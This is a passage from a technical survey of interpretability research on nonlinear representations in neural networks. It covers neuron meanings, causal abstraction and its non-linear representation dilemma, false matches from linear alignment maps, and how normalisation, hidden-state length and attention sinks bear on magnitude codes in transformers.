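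Such a layer could decode a magnitude code with only two neurons. Let p be a projection of the hidden state. A neuron with g = u = p has the activation p²/(1 + e⁻ᵖ), and one with g = u = −p has the activation p²/(1 + eᵖ). The two activations add up to exactly p², which would be enough to read "country" from the food axis. Difficulty in decoding is therefore not a good reason to expect magnitude codes to be rare.

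Nevertheless, most neurons seem to have simpler meanings. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata treated each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles". Preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B suggested that about 90 per cent of poles have one main job and another 7 per cent have two related jobs. Between 2 and 4 per cent remained unexplained. Separating the signs is fair for linear readout, because two meanings with opposite signs need only one threshold each.

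Cammarata argues that many apparently unrelated meanings come from a neuron extending its original function. A neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". An older example is a neuron in an image network that responded to both cats and cars. Cammarata now thinks it responds to a V shape they share, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). In the same news report, Chris Potts of Stanford University calls the essay little more than a hunch.

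The percentages depend on judgement. A looser definition of "one job" raises the share counted as having one, and including weaker activations tends to add related meanings. For example, a neuron for the Titanic responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Such cases are closer to the nested arrangement than to bands, because the weak meaning is a broader version of the strong one.

Shone and Dunlap, both at Anthropic, looked at what neurons add to the hidden state as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B responds to two seemingly unrelated things, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the Gospel writer John, but it promotes the word "John" in both cases. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled.

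A magnitude-coded neuron could pass this test because of the words "at once": it would contribute one concept when weak and another when strong, but never both together. Such a code is less likely because the neuron always adds a multiple of the same vector w, so later layers would have to treat a small amount of w as a different concept from a large amount. The two-neuron calculation shows that they could, but the researcher would need to test those layers to find out whether they do.

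### Telling a code from noise

A neuron with only one meaning often seems to have many when its activation is weak. Suppose a concept occurs in 1 per cent of texts and raises a neuron's activation by 4 on average, on top of normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. About 97 per cent of texts with an activation near 4 contain the concept, but only about one in 5,400 of those near 1 do. The texts near 1 are therefore an almost random sample, but a method that labels every activation range will still give them a label.

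A plot of how often each candidate concept occurs at each activation level can show the difference. With one meaning plus noise, a single concept becomes steadily more common as the activation rises, and no other concept stands out when it is weak. In a banded code, a second concept is common in the middle of the range and rarer on both sides. The pattern should also appear in a second dataset, since Bolukbasi and colleagues found that a direction's apparent meaning could change with the data.

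Researchers can also test how much weak activations matter by removing them. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, did this with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its blocks of neurons for each token. Setting the weakest 92.2 per cent of the activations in those blocks to zero raised the model's loss, a measure of its errors in predicting text, by only 2.9 per cent. Most of a neuron's influence came from activations in the top or bottom 3 per cent of its range.

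Tigges and colleagues also found that most neurons had a single role or one that mattered far more than the rest, although some had genuinely separate meanings. They distinguished these roles by the other neurons involved, so a model can determine an ambiguous neuron's meaning from context without relying on its strength. In a comparison with random text, written descriptions of the neurons predicted with 95 per cent accuracy whether they would fire on a passage. The descriptions were most precise for strong activations, so they are weaker evidence about moderate ones.

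The result on weak activations comes from one model. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) repeated the test on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters, allowing the same 2.9 per cent rise in loss. Gemma 3 models needed a far larger share of their neurons for each token, from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest. The share fell with size in all four dense model families, but the largest Gemma 3 model still needed about twenty times the number of neurons that the smallest did. Moderately weak activations therefore help some models predict text, whether or not they have separate meanings.

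A small rise in average loss can also hide rare but important effects. If the loss starts at 2 units per token, a 2.9 per cent rise adds 0.058 on average. That could be a small rise on every token, or a severe rise of 5.8 units on 1 per cent of tokens and no change on the rest.

Setting weak values to zero is also a poor test for a code like the one in the puzzle, where a country is present when the projection is close to zero. Moving −1 or +1 to zero leaves the point in the middle band, so the model would still answer correctly about country. It would lose only the sign, which represents food, and a researcher might conclude that the axis represents only food. The third entrant used a more direct test, moving the projection from one band to another and checking that the answer changed as the code predicts.

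## The dilemma for causal tests once linearity is dropped, 2025 to 2026

The entrant who moved texts between bands in BlueDot's puzzle already knew which directions to change. More often, researchers start with a guess about the algorithm a network uses and search its hidden states for that algorithm's variables, as in distributed alignment search. This search usually learns rotations, which cannot separate the tokens in an onion representation. Allowing any invertible map would remove that limit, but a 2025 theorem shows that a suitable map then exists for almost any network and any algorithm, even one the network doesn't use.

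### Matching a network to an algorithm

According to causal abstraction, a network implements an algorithm if matching interventions on both have matching effects. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, illustrate this with an algorithm that takes four bits. It checks whether the first two bits match and whether the last two match, and answers yes if the two checks agree. They pair it with a small network whose first layer has four units:

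- H₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)
- H₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)
- H₃ = max(0, x₃ − x₄)
- H₄ = max(0, x₄ − x₃)

H₁ and H₂ are equal only if the first two bits match, in which case both are zero. Together they correspond to the algorithm's check on the first pair, and H₃ and H₄ to its check on the last pair.

An interchange intervention can test this. In the base input 0, 0, 0, 1, the first pair matches and the last pair does not, so the answer is no. In the source input 0, 1, 0, 0, the first pair does not match. Copying the result of that check from the source into the base makes both checks fail, so they agree and the algorithm's answer becomes yes. Copying H₁ and H₂ from the source into the base should also change the network's answer to yes.

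Few networks keep each variable in its own units. Suppose an algorithm has variables u and v, but a layer's two units hold u + v and u − v. Copying either unit would change both variables. An alignment map converts the hidden state into the variables, so a researcher can replace one and convert the result back. If u and v are both 1, the units hold (2, 0). To set u to −1, the map converts (2, 0) into (1, 1), the researcher changes this to (−1, 1), and the inverse map returns (0, −2). The last step requires the map to be invertible.

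Researchers score a map by its interchange intervention accuracy, the share of interventions after which the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts. The map in this example is linear, but the definition of causal abstraction does not require it to be.

### A map for any network and any algorithm

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved what happens without that restriction. If the alignment map can be any invertible function of each layer, then every algorithm that solves a task is an abstraction of every network that meets five conditions:

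1. The possible inputs form a list, which may be infinite.
2. Different inputs produce different hidden states at every layer.
3. At every layer, some hidden state leads to each possible answer.
4. The network has enough layers and units to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one spare unit in each layer.
5. The network solves the task.

To see how the proof works, suppose there are four possible inputs, a layer with two units, and an algorithm with one inner variable. The map converts the four hidden states into the codes (1, 1), (2, 2), (3, 3) and (4, 4). The first number represents the algorithm's variable, and the second is spare. Either number identifies the input, so the first is enough to determine the variable's correct value.

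Copying the first number from input 3 into the code for input 1 gives (3, 1), which is not the code for any input. The map can therefore convert (3, 1) back into any hidden state that no input produces, and it uses one from which the network gives the answer that the algorithm predicts. There are 12 mixed codes like this, and the map needs an entry for each.

The general proof builds the map in this way, one layer at a time. A small enough change to a hidden state does not change the answer, so each answer has a region of states that lead to it. A region contains more points than any list of inputs, even an infinite one, so unused hidden states never run out.

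The map is in effect a lookup table that pairs each intervention with the answer it should produce. It requires only that the network's later layers can output each answer. Sutter and colleagues accept that this is an extreme form of overfitting.

Most of the conditions are reasonable for language models. Possible texts can be put in a list. Sutter and colleagues proved condition 2 for transformers with random weights, and Nikolaou and colleagues proved much the same for trained ones. Condition 3 can fail if a model has many more tokens than dimensions, because some tokens may then never get the highest score. This seems rare. Condition 4 rules out algorithms that need more sequential steps than the network has layers.

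The assumption of unlimited precision is more doubtful. In the proof, one number identifies the entire input, much as one number holds an entire stack in Siegelmann and Sontag's construction. A bfloat16 activation has 16 bits, so it can distinguish at most 65,536 inputs, far fewer than the number of possible sentences. The theorem therefore does not strictly apply to real hardware. This is only partly reassuring, because researchers often give each variable many dimensions, and experiments show that ordinary training can find maps with much the same fault.

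### What trained maps found

Sutter and colleagues began with a version of the matching task that uses vectors of four real numbers instead of bits. Their network had three layers of 16 units and was right more than 99 per cent of the time. They compared rotations with a nonlinear map, an invertible neural network with ten layers.

With rotations, the algorithm that checks both pairs fitted the third layer much less well than the earlier ones, which might suggest that the network keeps the two checks separate at first and later merges them. With the nonlinear map, accuracy was close to perfect at every layer, so the difference that supported this conclusion disappeared.

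The nonlinear map also scored over 80 per cent on networks with random weights, which had never learned to compare anything. The score is probably this high because a random layer still preserves its input. The map can then compare the vectors itself, treat the result as a variable, and after each swap produce a hidden state that leads to the required answer. Unlike a strong probe, the map also controls the network's output.

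Training did not find a good map for a third algorithm, which copied the first vector and did all the comparisons in the last step. No map got much above 50 per cent, although the theorem suggests that a perfect one should exist. The nonlinear map exceeded 99 per cent on its training data when trained on 1,000 examples but never exceeded 55 per cent when trained on 1.28 million, so it could memorise a small training set but not a large one.

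The network still carried information about the first vector, since no two sampled inputs had the same hidden state. But in the third layer the closest pairs were only about 0.0003 apart, compared with about 0.09 for the closest pairs with different answers. Such small differences are hard for a map to use.

**Networks with a known algorithm.** A further experiment gives stronger evidence because the researchers built a known algorithm into the network. The task involves three comparisons, A, B and C, and the answer is "(A and B) or (B and C)". This is equivalent to "B and (A or C)", so two algorithms with different intermediate steps always give the same answer.

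Sutter and colleagues trained one network to hold the intermediate results of the longer formula in chosen units of its second layer. With linear maps, the longer formula scored perfectly at that layer and the shorter one about 75 per cent. They trained another network on the shorter formula, which scored perfectly there, while the longer one scored about 65 per cent. With nonlinear maps, the gap between the right and wrong algorithms almost disappeared in both networks.

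This is strong evidence against the nonlinear maps, which could not distinguish two algorithms even when one was certainly present. It does not prove that linear maps are reliable in general, because the training put each variable in its own units, where a linear map can easily find it.

The largest experiments used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. In each prompt, one of two named people gives something to the other, and the model has to name the recipient. After "Ana and Ben found a map. Ben gave it to", the right answer is "Ana". The hypothesised algorithm has one variable, recording whether the giver is the first or the second person named.

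Only the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned this task. But with a nonlinear map, models of every size matched the algorithm perfectly when their weights were random. The two smallest models matched it less well after training than before.

Sutter and colleagues also followed the 410-million-parameter model through training. The model began to learn the task around step 3,000, but an eight-layer map was nearly perfect from the start. Maps with one or two layers became perfect only later in training. Rotations were nearly perfect only in the fully trained model, and their accuracy roughly followed the model's. Sutter and colleagues say that this inclines them towards the linear hypothesis, but that they cannot formally justify the inclination. The rotations sometimes scored higher than the model, so they may have learned part of the task too.

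An untrained model can score 100 per cent under intervention while giving wrong answers without it. Converting a hidden state into variables and back leaves it unchanged, so an alignment map cannot improve the model's ordinary answers. These models fail condition 5, and strictly speaking the algorithm is not an abstraction of them. Interchange intervention accuracy does not measure this failure because it counts only runs with a swap.

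If the giver is the first person named in both the base and the source, swapping the variable should not change the model's answer. A perfect score on an untrained model requires the swap to turn wrong answers into right ones on these pairs, which is a warning sign. Researchers could report these pairs separately, along with the model's accuracy without any intervention.

### Missing variables and invented ones

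Researchers who allow only linear maps may miss variables that a network uses, such as the tokens in the 64-unit GRUs that repeated lists, but if they allow any map, they will find variables that are not there. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma and compare it to the earlier debate about how powerful a probe should be.

One compromise is to allow a nonlinear map but fix its form in advance, as Csordás and colleagues did with the onion intervention. Their map cannot act as a general lookup table, which reduces the risk of a false match. Some risk remains, because the intervention also worked on large GRUs that stored each position linearly.

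Testing a map on new kinds of input is another safeguard. In the main Pythia experiments, the test sentences were new, but the names in them could appear in training. When Sutter and colleagues tested on names that were absent from training, the nonlinear map failed on the untrained 410-million-parameter model. It still worked perfectly on the trained model, where a linear map did reasonably well. The map for the untrained model had probably learned facts about particular names, while the map for the trained model could use something the model computes for any name.

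This is the best evidence in the study that researchers can use nonlinear maps without finding algorithms in every network, but it depends on choosing the right kind of new input. In the matching task, the test vectors were also new, and the map still scored over 80 per cent on random networks. Generalisation rules out a map that has memorised its training examples, but a map that has learned to do the comparison itself will also generalise.

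### Which maps should count

Philosophers have faced a similar problem in defining when a physical system carries out a computation. In the 1960s, Hilary Putnam and others proposed that it does so if some mapping takes the system's states to the computation's states and preserves the steps between them. As Geiger and colleagues recount, a series of "triviality arguments" then convinced many philosophers that this condition was too easy to satisfy. David Chalmers responded by requiring the system to have separate parts whose causal relations match those of the computation.

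Geiger and colleagues develop that response with causal abstraction, which makes the matching precise but leaves open which mappings to allow. They warn that looser rules may lead researchers to credit a system with too many representations. They think the most productive approach to the question is through generalisation and prediction.

One of their examples, a second system for the four-bit task, shows how much a mapping can contribute. The system has two inner variables. D₁ records whether the first pair matches. D₂ is computed directly from all four bits and holds the final answer, which the output copies. No variable records whether the last pair matches.

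An invertible map can create one. It keeps D₁ and replaces D₂ with a new variable that is true when D₁ and D₂ agree:

| First pair matches (D₁) | Final answer (D₂) | New variable: last pair matches |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | No | No |
| No | Yes | No |
| No | No | Yes |

In the new variables, the system is exactly the original algorithm, with a check on each pair and a final comparison. Every intervention on the algorithm has a counterpart in the system with the same effect. For example, changing the first check without changing the second requires changing D₁ and D₂ together.

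Geiger and colleagues describe this as dividing the same system into different variables, depending on which operations one treats as basic. This position is consistent, and the two descriptions make the same predictions. But the new description would mislead someone who wants to know whether the system compares the last pair in a separate step, because the map produces that comparison by combining two other variables. That combination is also nonlinear, since two variables agree exactly when their exclusive-or is false.

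A successful match is therefore not evidence that an algorithm is the only one that fits. Sutter and colleagues cite work by Méloux and colleagues, also from 2025, which found that several algorithms can align with one network and that one algorithm can align with different parts of it. Because of this problem, known as non-identifiability, researchers should also test competing algorithms. If the algorithms fit equally well, researchers cannot tell from the test which one the network uses.

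### Linear maps that join unrelated directions

Restricting alignment maps to linear functions prevents the lookup table in the 2025 theorem, but *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) showed that it still allows some false matches. The paper's examples need only two directions in the hidden state, a discriminative direction that separates inputs by some property and a steering direction that changes the output. A linear map can join the two so that the property appears to control the output, even if the network never connects them.

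Suppose someone adds one neuron to a language model to encode whether a sentence's subject is masculine or feminine. No later unit uses the neuron's output, so the model's behaviour does not change. The model also has a direction that controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. English verbs do not change with the subject's gender, so intervening on gender should not change "is" to "are".

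To see how a linear map can produce that result anyway, let x be the new neuron, with −1 for masculine and +1 for feminine. Let y be the position along the verb direction, where a positive value gives a plural verb. Both subjects are singular, so both have y = −3. The map converts (x, y) into the variables x and y − 2x, and the researcher replaces only x:

| State | x | y | y − 2x | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
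| Base: "the man" | −1 | −3 | −1 | Singular |
| Source: "the woman" | 1 | −3 | −5 | Singular |
| Base with x from the source | 1 | 1 | −1 | Plural |

Converting back must keep y − 2x at −1. With x now equal to 1, y must rise to 1, which makes the verb plural. The neuron still does nothing, but the map has changed y and made the change look like an effect of x.

Sutter and colleagues give the general formula for a swap of one variable:

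new state = base + [r · (source − base)] w

The vector r determines what the map reads from the two states, and w determines what it adds to the base. A linear map requires only that r · w = 1, so r and w can point in very different directions. In the example, r is (1, 0) and w is (1, 2).

They prove that a false match of this kind exists whenever the steering effect can be strong enough for a swap between inputs with different values of the property to change the output, yet too weak for a swap between inputs with the same value to change it. If two women in the example had x values that differed by 0.5, a swap between them would move y by 1, which is too little to take it from −3 past zero.

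A rotation has less freedom because r and w must be the same vector of length 1. If the two states differ only in x, a rotation can move y by at most half that difference. In the example, it would raise y from −3 to −2, and the verb would stay singular. But if masculine and feminine subjects were at −4 and +4, it could raise y by 4 and make the verb plural. Sutter and colleagues prove a second theorem for rotations, which requires this kind of wide separation. Tests that use rotations are therefore less likely to give misleading results, but they still can.

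### Gender and verbs

Sutter and colleagues looked for such false matches in ordinary language models, without adding any neurons. They used maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. Each map rotated the whole hidden state, then applied an invertible linear map to two of the resulting coordinates. They trained these maps on pairs of sentences to make a feminine subject produce a plural verb and a masculine subject a singular one.

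In Pythia 1B, these maps affected the verb strongly and more consistently than rotations did. In Qwen2 1.5B, the best map typically multiplied the odds of the target verb form over the other form by about 17, compared with about 8 for the best rotation. In GPT-2 Medium, the best rotation multiplied the odds by about 13, compared with about 12 for the best of the more flexible maps. For comparison, the same type of map multiplied the odds by about 74 in Pythia 1B when trained on real subject-verb agreement.

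The GPT-2 result suggests that rotations may not solve the problem, because a rotation alone was enough to make gender affect the verb. Sutter and colleagues leave open whether that rotation had found a parasite feature.

This example does not fully satisfy the definition of causal abstraction. The theorem's proof counts a swap between two inputs with the same value as successful if the output stays the same, which is right only if the model already gives the answer the algorithm predicts. Without any swap, the model uses a singular verb after "the woman", but under the invented rule it should be plural. A swap between two feminine subjects leaves the verb singular, so it should count as an error. The researchers trained these swaps to have no effect and did not count them as errors. As with the untrained Pythia models, checking the model's ordinary answers would expose the false match.

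### Carrying the one

That check does not help with two-digit addition, which Llama 3.1 8B gets right about 99 per cent of the time. A plausible algorithm adds the ones digits, records whether there is a 1 to carry, and uses that to adjust the tens digit. An earlier benchmark for interpretability methods proposed the carry as a variable to look for, but rotations had failed to find it.

An intervention on the carry should change the answer by 10. For example, 27 + 64 = 91 involves a carry, so copying in the "no carry" value from 18 + 11 = 29 should change 91 to 81. Sutter and colleagues found that their slightly more flexible maps did this on new sums. A researcher would hope for this result from a sensible algorithm, a capable model and a linear map.

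They then trained maps to make the carry change the answer by other amounts, from 1 to 9. No reasonable method of addition changes the sum by 7 when there is a carry, but for every amount the maps gave the required answer at least 96.6 per cent of the time. The success for 10 is therefore weak evidence that the model uses this variable. Like Hewitt and Liang's random tags, these extra runs measure how well the method does when there is nothing real to find.

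Two more tests support the same conclusion. In the first, the researchers moved hidden states to points across the two-dimensional plane the map had selected and recorded how the answer changed. Sums with and without a carry were separated along one diagonal, while moving a hidden state along the other changed the answer. The second test applied the same method to real subject-verb agreement, and singular and plural subjects already lay in the regions that produced their own verb forms.

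They also removed the plane from the hidden state. Accuracy fell from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent, compared with an average of 99.12 per cent after removing random planes. The drop is about two and a half times the standard deviation among the random planes, so the plane may contribute slightly, but the model clearly does not depend on it. Language models can sometimes compensate for missing parts, so Sutter and colleagues do not treat this test as conclusive on its own.

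The problem also appears outside arithmetic, in a similar test on sentiment. The researchers gave Llama sentences that described food or entertainment with two positive or two negative adjectives, and asked for the overall sentiment. They trained a map to make the topic control the answer, with entertainment counting as positive and food as negative. On new nouns and adjectives, swapping the topic made the target answer about 37 times more likely relative to the other. The map thus generalised to new words even though topic should not determine sentiment. Swaps between sentences on the same topic also changed the probabilities, although swapping equal values should have no effect.

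Makelov and colleagues had warned in 2024 of a related "interpretability illusion", in which an intervention combines a direction that has no effect on the output with a normally dormant direction that does. Wu and colleagues replied that using directions with no effect of their own does not automatically make an intervention misleading. Parasite features are harder to dismiss this way, because both directions can be active in normal use. The model might use gender to choose a pronoun and the verb direction to choose a verb, but the connection between the two is false.

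Deciding whether two directions are unconnected can still be difficult, and Sutter and colleagues define independence only informally. In English grammar, gender does not affect verb number. But a carry should affect the tens digit, so the evidence against that map comes from the other amounts, the layout of the plane and the removal test. Those results concern only the variable that the map found. Llama may still compute a carry elsewhere, perhaps in a nonlinear form that these maps cannot find.

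## The search in large transformers, 2025 to 2026

Transformers rescale each hidden state before the next block of layers reads it, so the overall length of a state is poorly suited to storing information. Rescaling keeps the relative sizes within the state, so magnitude codes and onion representations remain possible. Most direct tests on language models have been about length, and few could have detected magnitude codes or onion representations.

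### What normalisation removes

In most current language models, each block computes

new h = h + F(Norm(h))

where h is the hidden state at one token and F stands for the block's attention and feed-forward layers. LayerNorm, the older kind of normalisation, subtracts the mean of the activations and divides by their standard deviation. RMSNorm skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square, which is the length of the vector divided by the square root of the number of dimensions. Both then apply learned weights to each unit. Multiplying every activation by ten leaves the result almost exactly the same. McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026), in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, conclude that a block's computation depends on the direction of h far more than on its scale.

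A block therefore cannot read a pure norm code directly, but the network can read it indirectly, because the unnormalised h skips F and is added to the block's output. Suppose two states have the same direction but lengths 1 and 2. The block receives the same normalised input for both, so it adds the same vector to each. If that vector has length 1 and is perpendicular to the states, it turns the shorter state by 45 degrees and the longer one by about 27. The two states now differ in direction, which the next block can read.

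A magnitude code can survive normalization without a workaround. If its four points lie at −3, −1, +1 and +3, and the rest of the hidden state has a constant length of 4, then the point at −3 belongs to a vector of length 5. Rescaling that vector to length 1 moves the point to −0.6. The same calculation puts the other three points at about −0.24, about +0.24 and +0.6. The four points stay in the same order, and a linear readout still fails on them.

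An onion representation also survives rescaling to length 1, except when a list repeats a single token. If each token's scale is 0.4 times the one before, the list (b, a, a) has the state b + 0.56a. Rescaling gives about 0.87b + 0.49a, and the ratio between the coefficients is still 0.56. But the lists (a), (a, a) and (a, a, a) have the states a, 1.4a and 1.56a, which all become the same vector. A constant component elsewhere in the state would fix this by giving the network a reference for the coefficients. It would also help with peeling, since a block has to subtract b at its original size to remove it but receives only the rescaled state.

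The architecture does not force linear codes on a model either, though researchers sometimes argue that it does because every block adds its output to a running total, the residual stream. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* points out that each term in the total depends nonlinearly on the earlier ones, through both the normalisation and the feed-forward layers, so adding a vector at one layer changes everything the later layers add. Any network without a running total can also be written as a sum over its layers, with a weight of one on the latest layer and zero on the rest, so the sum by itself guarantees very little about whether the codes are linear.

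### Length as a control on confidence

Language models use the length of the hidden state in at least one way. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) studied neurons in the last layer that have large output weights but barely affect the score of any particular token. In GPT-2 Small, these neurons write almost entirely to about a dozen of the 768 dimensions, to which the output layer gives almost no weight. This lengthens the hidden state, so the final normalisation divides it by a larger number, which shrinks the gaps between the token scores.

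Suppose two candidate tokens have scores that differ by 2, so that the model gives the first about 7.4 times the probability of the second. Doubling the length of the state halves the difference to 1 and lowers the ratio to 2.7, so the first token is still more likely but the model is less confident.

To test this explanation, Stolfo and colleagues set each neuron to its average value twice, once letting the normalisation scale change in response and once holding it fixed. Fixing the scale made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons, but it made a large difference for six of the confidence neurons, in some cases removing most of the effect. They found confidence neurons in several model families, in models as large as Llama 2 7B.

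Here length roughly represents how unsure the model is, and it affects the output. This is the closest thing to a working norm code in these models, but a linear readout could probably still recover the information, because each neuron adds its output along a fixed vector and a weighted sum can measure how much it added.

The mechanism also seems to matter little to average performance. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, removed normalisation from all four sizes of GPT-2. They replaced the standard deviation with a fixed number, one normalisation layer at a time, and trained the model a little after each replacement. Afterwards, the confidence neurons had no effect. Loss on held-out web text was 0.067 higher in the smallest model than in a copy with the same extra training, and 0.025 higher in the largest.

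Their training also pushed the states at different positions towards the same standard deviation before the output layer. The models still predicted text well, so they could not have depended heavily on differences in the states' length at that point, unless the extra training moved the information elsewhere. However, the largest model became extremely overconfident on a few sequences in one dataset, which raised its mean loss on that dataset to 130 while the median stayed near 1. This is consistent with the model having lost a way to control its confidence.

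### Probes on direction and on length

*A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* reports the most direct search for norm codes, comparing linear probes on raw states, rescaled states and length alone. It covers seven models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters and four datasets, one on truthfulness, one on toxicity and two on sentiment. Across the 28 combinations of model and dataset, rescaling reduced probe accuracy by at most 0.9 percentage points. Probes on length alone were 45 to 58 per cent accurate, where chance is 50 per cent.

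This is good evidence that these models do not store truthfulness, toxicity or sentiment as longer or shorter vectors. But a linear probe on length can only apply a single threshold, so the test could miss some patterns. If states with a feature had middling lengths, and states without it were either short or long, the probe would do badly for the same reason that it fails on the four points. A small nonlinear probe on length would detect such a pattern and need very little extra compute.

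Comparing linear probes on raw and rescaled states can't detect a magnitude code or an onion representation. Rescaling preserves both codes, and linear probes can't read either one, so the probes would fail on both sets of states.

In the study, linear probes for sentiment in short film reviews reached 88 to 93 per cent in the Llama and Qwen models but only 72 per cent in Gemma 2 9B. Length does not explain the difference, since the length probe for Gemma scored 49 per cent. The choice of layer or the way the probe was fitted may well explain it, but a nonlinear code would produce the same pattern, so the result is worth following up with nonlinear methods.

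The study also found that the length of hidden states affects how well steering works. The researchers turned hidden states towards a concept, then varied their length while keeping the direction fixed. At the strongest setting, the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, was 152 times its normal value at the original length and 84 times when the length was increased by 20 per cent. The effect on the concept changed by no more than 2.5 percentage points across all the lengths tested.

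They suggest that a longer vector has more room for other information. This is hard to reconcile with the architecture, because the next block rescales the vector and so receives the same input whatever the vector's length. The extra length can matter only when later blocks add their outputs to the vector. Those additions are then smaller by comparison, so the steered state keeps more of its direction through the remaining layers. Under either explanation, the result concerns the stability of a badly disrupted model and is not evidence that length stores a concept.

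### Perturbing direction and length

Vardhan and Teja (2026), in *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations*, changed the magnitude and direction of hidden states separately. They either scaled a state up or down or rotated it in a random direction, choosing the amounts so that both changes moved the state the same distance δ. For a state of length 20 and δ = 5, this means multiplying it by 0.75 or 1.25, or rotating it by about 14 degrees.

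They applied these changes at every token in layers 8 to 15 of Pythia-410M, a 24-layer language model. They then measured the loss on 281 sentences from Wikipedia and the accuracy on 200 pairs of sentences that differ in subject-verb agreement, such as "the dogs run" and "the dogs runs". Before any change, the loss was 4.107 and the accuracy was 89.5 per cent.

| Distance δ | Added loss, scaling | Added loss, rotation | Fall in agreement accuracy, scaling (points) | Fall in agreement accuracy, rotation (points) |
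|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.70 | 3.76 | 20.4 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 3.26 | 7.06 | 33.5 | 12.4 |
| 15 | 4.60 | 7.72 | 36.0 | 22.1 |

At δ = 1, rotation added about 43 times as much loss as scaling, so it harmed general prediction more, but scaling did more harm to agreement. Vardhan and Teja conclude that direction mainly affects attention, while length mainly affects processing that passes through LayerNorm.

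The two changes cover the same distance but are not really comparable, because LayerNorm removes a change of scale before the next block reads the state and does not remove a rotation. The architecture alone would therefore produce a large difference in loss, whatever the model stored in direction or magnitude. The distances also diverge with depth. At δ = 5, rotated states ended up 124 units from their original positions in the last layer, and scaled states 39. Vardhan and Teja report this divergence and accept that it contributes to the difference in loss.

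Changing a state's scale also affects its direction once a later block adds to it. If a block adds a perpendicular vector of length 5 to a state of length 20, the state turns by 14 degrees. It turns by 18 degrees if the state has been scaled to 15, and by 11 degrees if it has been scaled to 25. Repeating this over eight layers changes how much earlier layers contribute relative to later ones, so the fall in agreement accuracy may have come from changes in direction.

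The agreement result is also odd, because the model still picked the right verb 88 per cent of the time even though rotation at δ = 5 raised its perplexity from about 61 to about 2,600. Possibly the rotation affected both sentences in a pair similarly, so that its effects largely cancelled out, while scaling affected them differently. Giving both sentences exactly the same change would test this.

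The researchers report that length correlates with a word's depth in the syntax tree, which they take as evidence that length encodes grammar. The correlation is 0.142, so length accounts for about 2 per cent of the variation in depth. Scaling the states at random reduced the correlation by 75 per cent, but random scaling would weaken any correlation with length. Length alone predicted a word's part of speech correctly 30 per cent of the time, against 17 per cent by chance. Direction alone was correct 82 per cent of the time, almost as often as the full state.

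The pattern does not hold across architectures. In TinyLlama, which uses RMSNorm, scaling raised the loss about five times as much as rotation at small distances. In OPT-1.3B, which uses LayerNorm, rotation did more harm, but restoring the original attention outputs helped more after scaling than after rotation, the reverse of the result in Pythia. Vardhan and Teja suspect that the type of normalisation explains the differences. But RMSNorm also removes overall scale, and a fixed distance is a bigger relative change in a model with shorter hidden states, so the effect of hidden-state length needs to be ruled out first.

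### Very large activations at the first token

The length of a token's state varies most at the start of a text. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* reports that in Qwen 2.5 7B, the standard deviation of length was 7 per cent of the mean for the last token of a prompt and 479 per cent across all prompt tokens. Much of the variation across all tokens comes from the first token, whose state can be far longer than the others.

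A few activations account for the extra length. McClendon and colleagues describe how these can be hundreds or thousands of times the typical size and barely change with the input. They usually sit at an "attention sink", a token that receives attention when a head has nothing useful to attend to. The head must still attend to something because its attention weights have to add up to one, and under the usual left-to-right attention, the first token is the only one that every token can attend to.

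This token's length marks it as the sink, as in a norm code, but a threshold on one activation also finds it because the same few units are always the large ones. In Pythia-410M, the three largest units stayed the same across ten unrelated passages. Which units these are is a matter of chance, since three training runs of that model had none of their top three in common.

Later blocks do not need the length either. Suppose one activation is 1,000 and the other 1,023 are 1. RMSNorm turns these into about 32 and 0.03. The large activation becomes a fixed signal along one axis, and the block receives nearly the same direction whatever small values the others take.

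The size also has an explanation in training, unrelated to storing information. A token that many later tokens attend to also receives their gradients, the signals that adjust the weights. Normalisation divides those gradients by the root mean square of the token's state, so a state with a large magnitude limits them. McClendon and colleagues removed large activations one at a time and found that the gradient rose as the overall scale fell, with the product of the two staying between 0.89 and 0.95. Removing the largest had no special effect.

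Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026), in *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, tested what information a sink holds. They trained linear probes on the state at each position to identify which of four topics a Wikipedia passage covered. At the strongest sinks in Qwen 2.5 3B, the probes were right 22 per cent of the time, slightly below chance. This is expected, because the first token attends only to itself, so its state can't summarise the rest of the text.

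The state carries the identity of the first token. Llama and Mistral models put the same special start token before every text, so the signal is constant. Qwen does not, and in two of its attention heads the identity of the first word explained 91 and 86 per cent of the variation in the main component of the output. When Ruscio and colleagues moved the start token to position 8 in Llama 3.2 1B, a sink appeared there, so the marker depends more on the particular token than on its position. Both the marker and the token's identity can be read from the state's direction.

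### The candidates in language models

In August 2025, Geiger and colleagues wrote that no causal variable was known to have a nonlinear representation in a pretrained large language model. A causal variable is a quantity the model computes that changes its output when researchers intervene on it. Geiger and colleagues knew of the onion representation, but it came from small recurrent networks. BlueDot's puzzle model, published later, has a nonlinear code that affects its answers, but it is a small classifier that its makers probably trained to have such a code.

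Lee and colleagues list the main counterexamples to the linear hypothesis in their survey of September 2026. These are the entries for language models:

| Feature | Models | Representation according to the survey | Does it defeat a linear readout? |
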